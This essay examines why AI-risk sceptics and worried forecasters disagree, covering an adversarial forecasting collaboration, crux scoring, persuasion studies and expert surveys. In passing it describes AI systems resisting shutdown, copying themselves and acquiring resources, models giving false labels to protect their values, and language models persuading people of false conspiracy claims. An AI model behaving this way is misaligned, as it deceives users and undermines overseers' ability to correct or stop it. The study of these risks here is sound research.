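The worried group changed their forecasts more than the sceptics did, but not mainly because the sceptics had persuaded them. Six of the worried group lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six cited the public and political reaction to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were taking AI more seriously than these participants had expected. A fourth had found that humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than they had thought, and a fifth had come to put more weight on futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics,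 five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

Adversarial collaborations often leave people's views mostly unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the surveyed researchers who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers had often run new studies together. The participants in the AI project had mostly exchanged opinions about events decades away, so they had even less reason to change their minds.

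### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. For the case that the risk is high, the two lists matched closely.

| Worried participants' own arguments | The sceptics' account of them |
|---|---|
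| Nobody knows how to solve alignment, which is hard | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| AI is improving fast | AI has improved fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Past rates are a poor guide to a technology this new | Past rates are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
| Short-term incentives may make developers careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
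| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Powerful technology that people barely understand is inherently risky |

A sceptic the report calls Blake came close to passing Caplan's test. When asked for the worried side's best arguments, Blake wrote in that side's voice and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

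The worried participants also restated the sceptics' argument well. They reported the sceptics' views that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably control dangerous AI as they have controlled other technologies. Their list left out the sceptics' point that 2100 is too soon, though a couple of worried participants mentioned delays in putting AI to use. It also left out the point that there is little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people.

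That second omission may point to a real misunderstanding. Sceptics argued that AI could have an enormous range of goals, and that wiping out humanity would help with only a small portion of them. Worried participants argued that it would help with most. The two sides seem to have been counting different things. Few goals are about killing people, as the sceptics said, but if instrumental convergence is true, many goals give an AI some reason to take the resources people live on. A sceptic called Gus thought an AI might be just as happy to spend all its time on pure mathematics. A worried participant could reply that an AI trying to do as much mathematics as possible would have a reason to take every computer it could get.

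Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that the disagreement was not caused by misunderstanding, poor participant quality or lack of effort. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same phrase in its summary, but the full report's conclusion calls the evidence "strong". "Moderate" seems right, for two reasons.

The researchers judged the restatements. During the project, nobody asked participants whether their opponents had understood them, though that question is central to both Caplan's test and Dennett's first rule. The nearest substitute was a question about satisfaction with the other group. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the worried participants, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some participants, possibly on both sides, added that their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

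Listing three arguments is also fairly easy. The people who overrated their knowledge of sewing machines could presumably have named the parts. To show that they understood instrumental convergence, the sceptics would have had to explain how it is supposed to follow from ordinary goals and which steps of the argument they rejected. Some of them may have done this on the calls, but the survey didn't require it.

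Even so, Alexander's explanation looks much weaker than it did after the tournament. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this one subject, read material that supporters of the case chose for them and questioned specialists directly. If the case were sound and the sceptics had only needed more time and better teachers, at least a few of them should have raised their forecasts a lot. Among the sceptics whose forecasts the report lists in detail, the largest rise was from 0.4% to 1.1%.

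By Caplan's reasoning, this should count against the AI risk case, since people who could explain it still rejected it. But it should count equally against the sceptics' case, which the worried participants could explain and also rejected. The inference is also weaker because the researchers chose sceptics who had stayed sceptical through months of argument in the tournament. Even if nine in ten people who understood the AI risk case came to accept it, a project that recruited only from the remaining tenth would still find 11 sceptics who were hard to move.

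### What a crux is worth

The groups came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants worked on 33 of these for about ten minutes each and on four for about an hour each. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance they would then give to an existential catastrophe by 2100.

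A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely to go either way. If AI killed 100,000 people next year, most sceptics would change their minds, but they hardly expect it, so waiting to see whether it happens will probably teach them nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a much better crux. A worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to average out to the present estimate:

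20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

Someone whose numbers averaged 15% would already expect to become less worried, and should lower their estimate now.

To measure the value of the crux, the researchers used a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who says p, and is right to, should expect a penalty of:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

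The participant's expected penalty is 0.562 at 25%, 0.232 at 6.2% and 0.608 at 29.7%. Once the crux has an answer, the expected penalty is therefore 20% × 0.232 + 80% × 0.608 = 0.533. Resolving the crux reduces the expected penalty by 0.029, or about 5% of the original 0.562. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce it to zero.

That example describes the typical worried participant's best question. For the typical sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% of what the oracle could offer. But different people had different best questions, and the best question for a whole group was worth much less, about 1% for the sceptics and about 2% for the worried participants.

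Each of those two questions was about people the group already trusted. The sceptics would learn most from finding out whether the median superforecaster had come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The worried participants would learn most from finding out whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, had halved their own estimates. If they had, the median worried participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. Participants probably assumed that people they respect would change their minds only for a good reason, so their answers are less deferential than they seem.

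Several favourite topics of public debate had no value as evidence for the median member of either group. These included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, whether the government would require tests of AI before release, and whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the kind of subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. One worried participant thought such examples would be easy to produce. Experiments like the one that made Miller more willing to believe that AI can want things might therefore have had little effect on these two groups.

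### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a perfect shared crux with two invented people. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. They agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Once they know whether the explosion has happened, they will agree almost entirely about the chance of extinction.

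No question did this for the real participants. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR is an organisation that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. The researchers paired every sceptic with every worried participant, and some version of this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The pair with the typical result was Blake, the sceptic, and a worried participant the report calls Yael.

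| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds the abilities, both become more worried, but they end up further apart because Yael's estimate rises much more than Blake's. They move closer only if METR finds nothing, and then only because Yael's estimate falls a little. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities. Given that chance, the average gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, answering the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

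Blake and Yael would still be 19 or 30 points apart because, unlike Alice and Bob, they disagree about what the answer would mean. Some worried participants even thought a positive finding would be reassuring, since it would show evaluators could catch a dangerous system in time.

The sceptics' low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect any crux to raise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise their estimate to 20%, because that possibility alone would make their present estimate at least 2%. The most they can give such a discovery is 0.5%. They may well be persuadable, but only by something they are almost sure won't happen.

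Rosenberg and colleagues add that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100, and that there may be better questions, which they invite readers to find.

### What was left to disagree about

If misunderstanding and near-term forecasts explain little of the gap, different expectations about timing explain part of the rest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the worried participants gave 88%. But the worried participants' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems.

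A participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity or a severe fall in well-being. The two groups' forecasts of these outcomes over the next thousand years were surprisingly close.

| Median chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
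| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median.) Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The two groups therefore agree more about what governments should do than the label "sceptic" suggests. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary who shared most of the worried group's forecasts made a similar complaint. He found the emphasis on extinction misleading because he thought extinction about five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes.

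The wording accounts for only part of the gap, though. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

The groups also had different ideas of what normally happens. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everybody, while worried participants thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something cleverer than themselves.

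Teshi, a worried participant, described the same split in terms of probability. Sceptics multiply the chances of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a low probability of extinction, while worried people multiply the chances of the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low probability of survival. Soares had proposed the worried side's method as a check on Carlsmith's estimate. The sceptics' account of the worried side left out only this argument, but only one worried participant had offered it in the survey, so the researchers' comparison could easily have missed a real failure to understand it.

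Perhaps the deepest difference was over how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, experts chosen by the worried group would agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If they did agree, the median worried participant would cut their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Gus had argued about enough thought experiments at college to be highly sceptical of them. Sceptics cared much more about demonstrations, and their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities.

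This makes it hard to say whether the sceptics had found a flaw. They had not shown that any particular premise was false, but they doubted the argument because arguments of its kind have a poor record. That reason is legitimate, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula allows for the chance that an argument is wrong in some way nobody has noticed. But neither a better explanation of the argument nor a reply to any single objection will answer it. A defender would have to show that arguments like this one have been right more often than the sceptics think, or produce the kind of evidence they trust.

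### How far to trust the forecasts

With only 11 people in each group, many of the differences between cruxes could be due to chance. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing 11 people at random from each group, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The sceptics' favourite question ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of these draws, and the order of most of the rest was largely due to chance.

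People were also unreliable judges of what would change their minds. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that if this happened, they would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, so the event they first said would raise their estimate was now expected to lower it. Individual answers after the hour ranged from 6% to 90%. Worried participants often said that new policies would barely affect their views, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians had started to pay attention.

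Nobody has shown that people can forecast technology many decades ahead, and several participants said their own numbers were very rough. The trial gives better evidence about why these 22 people disagreed than about who was right.

### The cruxes in late 2026

At least one of the 2030 questions now seems to be answered. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists. Under the rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the final decision, and they would have to agree that AI had supplied the key pieces.

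The sceptics had given this a 20% chance, and the worried participants 10%. Such an achievement would have astonished most people in 2023, but neither group expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much, so it was close to useless as a crux. The median worried participant's estimate would be 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic's would be 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

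The METR question is different because an evaluator could report the dangerous abilities in any year, but the answer that nobody has found them can't be final until the end of 2030. That second answer is the one that would bring Blake and Yael closer together.

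## Testing whether a better explanation changes the verdict

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the case for AI risk and hardly changed their forecasts. But no matching group of sceptics received a worse explanation, so the project can't show how much the explaining mattered. An experiment could measure that by keeping an argument's premises fixed and varying only the text:

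1. Write the argument out as numbered premises and have its defenders approve the list.
2. Choose a published text that readers find unclear, and write a clearer one that relies on exactly the same premises.
3. Give each outsider one of the two texts at random.
4. Ask the outsiders to restate the premises, to see how well they understood them.
5. Ask how probable they think each premise and the conclusion are, before and after reading.

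Without the restatements, nobody could tell a better explanation from a merely more charming one.

| Compared with the unclear text, readers of the clear one | And their verdict is | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the premises better | More favourable | The unclear text hid something that mattered to these readers |
| Understand the premises better | The same | They reject a premise, or distrust arguments of this kind |
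| Understand the premises better | Less favourable | The unclear text hid a weakness |
| Understand them no better | More favourable | They like the style or trust the author |
| Understand them no better | The same | The rewrite failed, so the experiment has tested nothing |

In the second case, the answers about individual premises show where readers disagree with the argument, though they may be wrong to disagree. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the AI risk case, but several studies are similar enough to be useful.

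### Persuasion is not proof

A clear explanation can make a false claim persuasive. A friend who wrongly says that the last train leaves at ten would persuade anyone who hadn't seen the timetable. Clear writing is also easier to read, and people tend to mistake that ease for truth.

Language models can persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The models that argued for a theory could convince people to believe it. If a model had deceived a participant, the researchers told them so afterwards and had the model correct its false claims.

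The persuader's skill also matters. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025), ten models argued with 8,913 people about nine controversial topics, mostly against the view each person started with. The 2026 edition reports that the more capable models changed more minds, while the weaker ones often hardened people's original opinions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that leading models were more persuasive than people paid to persuade. Participants complied less over repeated rounds once they found out the AI was unreliable, but readers of an argument about extinction get no such feedback.

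The experiment therefore needs a second argument for comparison, one with a premise that both sides know is false, also written in clear and unclear versions. Suppose the clear version of the AI argument raises readers' estimates by 5 points more than the unclear version does, and the difference for the flawed argument is 4 points. Then most of the 5 points comes from good writing, which would help any argument, and at most 1 point comes from something better about the AI argument.

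### What AI researchers thought in 2022

Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight short texts and talks to about 28 machine learning researchers picked at random from authors at major conferences. The researchers scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine learning researcher, came first, with an average liking score of 5.7. A talk by Carlsmith, who had set out the case in six premises, came last. The researchers said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

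Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Gates and Burns's post pointed out that the items differed in content as well as style. Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred them because there was less to disagree with. The researchers also knew who had written each item, and one commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Everyone went through the items in the same order, and the ratings didn't measure whether an item had changed anyone's mind.

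Another reader told Gates and Burns that their study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the framing mattered. Under that assumption, a low score can only be evidence that a text framed its argument badly, not that the argument is flawed.

Gates had already interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and asked each about two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point in the conversation that it was valid, apparently meaning that they found it convincing.

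But 58 people also called the first argument invalid at some point. Only 95 gave an answer, so at least 18 must have given both verdicts. By the same calculation, at least 15 gave both verdicts on the argument about shutdown. Some may have changed their minds as they talked, and others may have accepted one part of the argument and rejected another.

People who rejected the arguments often disputed a particular premise. They said, for instance, that developers would catch the problems in testing or solve alignment in the course of ordinary work, which suggests they had followed the argument reasonably well. Others said nobody would design an AI's objective to make it resist being switched off. They may have missed a step, because defenders claim that almost any objective would have this effect, even if nobody designed it to.

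Unlike an essay, an interviewer can respond to each person's doubts. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the conversation. About half of those who answered a follow-up five or six months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The figure of 24 in 58 probably overstates how often people changed their minds, because Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unmoved. Gates also had no comparison group that talked to an interviewer about something else.

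The case has changed since then. About a fifth of the people Gates interviewed thought that humanity would never build AGI, most often because they saw no sign of it in the progress up to then. That reason is weaker now that AI systems can win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened more than a decade before forecasters expected, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Researchers who wanted empirical evidence can also read experiments like those by Lynch and colleagues, in which models gave false labels to protect their values. Anyone repeating these studies today would be testing a different case on researchers who have seen much more evidence.

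### Do sceptics know the basic concepts?

Field later gathered evidence on whether experts doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments. He found a weak link between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying. He also found that among experts fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

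Such links may arise because learning about the argument makes people worry, or because worried people read more, since those who find their first article silly rarely look for another. A taste for abstract argument could also lead someone both to learn the terms and to accept the conclusion. Any of these explanations could produce the correlation Field found.

The mix of people in his sample may explain much of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the five-point question about whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Suppose that they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that the standard deviations of the two answers were 1.2 and 1.3 points. Even if familiarity made no difference within any profession, the correlation would be:

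−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.7 × 2) ÷ (1.2 × 1.3) ≈ −0.18

Field's figure was −0.23. The 2 and the 1.3 are guesses, but they show that a few people who learned the terms for their jobs could produce most of such a link.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

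Teaching the concepts to randomly chosen sceptics would separate the effect of learning them from the effect of who chooses to learn them. Field's trial of four readings was too small to do this, and the readings made different arguments. His respondents liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best.

The Harvard book event showed the opposite pattern to Field's survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant correlation between how much people already knew and their estimates of the risk before the event. After Soares spoke for 13 minutes and answered questions for longer than that, the people who had known least were the most worried. Their confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, but nobody checked whether they could restate the argument. The survey had no comparison group, and Soares was one of its two authors.

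### Experiments on the public

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to keeping the content fixed. The researchers edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, one of which described AI in human terms. For example, what nobody understands is how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Readers in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

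A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, and their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. They also had less faith in safety testing, although Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, which could account for some of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views had changed about humans losing control of AI, which was the measure closest to the AI risk case.

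Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is encouraging for using readers' reactions to judge an argument, but replacing "think" with "mechanisms" doesn't supply a missing premise. They also excluded readers who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. A test of whether a better explanation helps would need to include those readers, because they are the ones a clearer text might help.

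Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that such warnings raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about current problems. This shows that people take in the warnings, but they might respond the same way to a false one.

The polls in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested different versions of the case for AI risk. About 570 Americans each estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again. Ten of the eleven arguments came from AI Impacts' list. The other was a dummy, presented as an argument about a threat to humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

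In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Readers rated the dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two arguments did worse at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

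The first, smaller poll listed counterarguments under each argument. In that poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Perhaps the counterarguments were good, or perhaps people took any list of counterarguments as a sign that an argument was weak. One reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to find out which.

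AI Impacts called the polls casual, and they were far too small to rank the arguments reliably. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed to read each text is:

16 × (standard deviation of people's changes ÷ difference to detect)²

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a difference of 1.3 points takes about 2,100 readers per text. The main poll had about 45 readers per argument.

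### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed the question. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X".

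| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have changed people's answers. People may treat a percentage as a choice of any number from 1 to 99, or they may have picked a number near the rarest example, a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president. To separate the two effects, readers proposed giving the rare examples as percentages or asking for odds after more ordinary examples.

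An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a 600-fold change.

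By contrast, the average argument in AI Impacts' main poll raised estimates by only 1.3 points from the pre-reading average of 24%, which increases the odds by about 7%. The way people entered their answers had a larger effect. They gave lower estimates when choosing between buttons that showed ranges, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem respectable. People using a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

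Experts can also seem more or less worried depending on the question. When researchers asked AI experts what worried them most, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses for comparison, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. These results are compatible because someone can take a 5% chance seriously and still worry more about something more likely.

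Many people evidently have no settled probability in mind and work one out when asked, so their absolute estimates are very weak evidence of how good an argument is. A randomised comparison is more useful, because both groups answer the same question and its wording should affect them about equally. But the two groups' texts must not suggest different numbers. In AI Impacts' polls, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all, and one commenter noticed that it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%. People who had started higher may simply have moved towards that figure.

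Outsiders can check their own verdicts in the same way, by writing down the probability as a percentage and, on another day, as 1 in X. If the two answers differ by a factor of a thousand, being "unconvinced" is poor evidence of a flaw in the argument. An objection to a particular premise is more useful than either number. When researchers told Gates that developers would catch dangerous behaviour in testing, they made a claim that other people could investigate.

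## Relying on other people's judgement

An outsider who can't investigate whether testing would catch dangerous AI has to decide whom to believe about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
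3. other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal qualifications;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Most of this evidence is about whether the conclusion is likely to be true. It rarely shows whether an unconvincing argument is flawed or only badly explained, unless the person judging it has seen more of the argument than the public has.

### How the experts argue

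Novices can't check most of an expert's premises, but they can follow a debate. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and he rebuts none of hers, she probably knows the subject better. Goldman thinks this gives the novice some reason to believe her conclusion. He warns against judging by quickness and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have.

Debates about AI risk are rarely so one-sided. Hubinger had a good reply to Belrose and Pope's comparison with memorising, but no measurements showing that training favours schemers. Yudkowsky answered part of Karnofsky's objection about tools, but not the main part. A novice who counted the points on each side would probably call both exchanges a draw.

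Keeping score also works only if capable critics have taken part in the debate. In a 2020 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the classic arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom had received too little scrutiny given how much people relied on them. People had chosen careers and made donations partly because of these arguments, yet hardly anyone had published a detailed criticism.

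Garfinkel had several objections of his own. He thought the classic arguments tended to rely on a sudden jump in ability. In them, an AI's abilities and its goals were separate problems, although engineers usually work on both together. He also thought it was too quick a step from saying that most possible goals are dangerous to saying that the goals of real systems would be. He didn't conclude that the risk was negligible, and he still thought the subject deserved more work.

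Garfinkel's complaint applies less in 2026, at least to the argument about power-seeking. Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad and other philosophers have since examined that argument closely, and have mostly found that it lacks support rather than that it is wrong. But Garfinkel's general point still holds. Karnofsky was wrong when he once read experts' silence as a sign of a hidden objection, and it would be just as wrong to read a lack of published objections as a sign that an argument is sound.

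### When agreement adds nothing

If many experts agree, a novice may feel safe in following them. Goldman shows with some simple probability why this can be a mistake. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H, and the novice has already allowed for that. If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply the odds of H by a further likelihood ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

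If X is a guru and Y a devoted follower, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in this ratio are then 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. If Y instead adopts only 40% of X's opinions, but is no more likely to adopt true ones than false ones, both probabilities are 0.4 and the ratio is still 1.

When Y agrees with X, the agreement is informative only if Y might have noticed a mistake that X had missed. For example, Y may have run a separate experiment, or thought of new objections to X's reasons and found that the objections failed.

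Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice starts at even odds and that the first expert's opinion doubles them. Nine more experts then agree.

| How the other nine reached their view | Each multiplies the odds by | Chance that H is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 | 99.9% |
| From the first expert, with some checking | 1.2 | 91% |
| From the first expert, with no checking | 1 | 67% |

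On these numbers, three independent experts who reject H would outweigh the first expert and any number of followers.

Many people who accept the AI risk case learned it from the same few sources, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the people in AI safety "a small world" and mentions that two of the most prominent, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. Their marriage doesn't show that either copied the other's views. Christiano has disagreed with Yudkowsky about learning from earlier failures, so he evidently checks what he reads.

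It is more useful to ask what each supporter would have done if the argument had been bad. Karnofsky studied the argument, publicly rejected it and later changed his mind, so his support is better evidence than that of someone who accepted it on first reading. Agreement among safety researchers is harder to interpret because people who found the argument unconvincing mostly went to work on something else, so we should expect those who stayed to mostly agree.

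Dismissal can spread in the same way. If an AI researcher ignored the case for AI risk because colleagues did, this gave outsiders no extra evidence against it.

### Who endorses the case

In 2012, Karnofsky complained that the case for AI risk lacked impressive supporters, but it now has plenty. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have urged a slowdown, and that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose an "existential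 threat to humanity".

These people and documents don't all support the same claim. Someone could sign the letter out of concern about cyberattacks or unemployment without believing that AI will have goals of its own. A company has to warn investors about risks in its prospectus, and its lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. Hubinger does endorse the central claim, but he worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, so he didn't arrive at it independently of Yudkowsky.

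A survey has the advantage of including people who wouldn't have volunteered an opinion. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, the largest survey of its kind at the time. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

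Worry about AI therefore extends beyond the small field of AI safety. But only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The answers were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked a different group about the same outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, since the second question only added a particular cause. The respondents were experts in building AI, but not necessarily in forecasting its effects on the world. They also answered before AI agents were widely used, and might answer differently today.

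### What the experts stand to gain

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Favourable results are so common in company-sponsored studies that a reader learns little from another, but an unfavourable result deserves attention.

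By that standard, a warning from an AI developer should be persuasive, because it seems bad for business. But people disagree about what is good for the business. The warnings fit two common interpretations described in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI. One is that developers know the technology best, so their fear must be justified. The other is that they want to slow a ruinously expensive race that none of them can win.

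Some warnings are harder to explain as strategy. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned the day before, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Someone who gives up a job over a belief probably holds it sincerely.

Companies can also show sincerity by giving up money. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an argument about this between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic. Amodei listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 while it built better safeguards. Calvin pointed to the company's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and to the fact that it had abandoned a commitment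 to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and said the company had needed more flexibility in its commitments.

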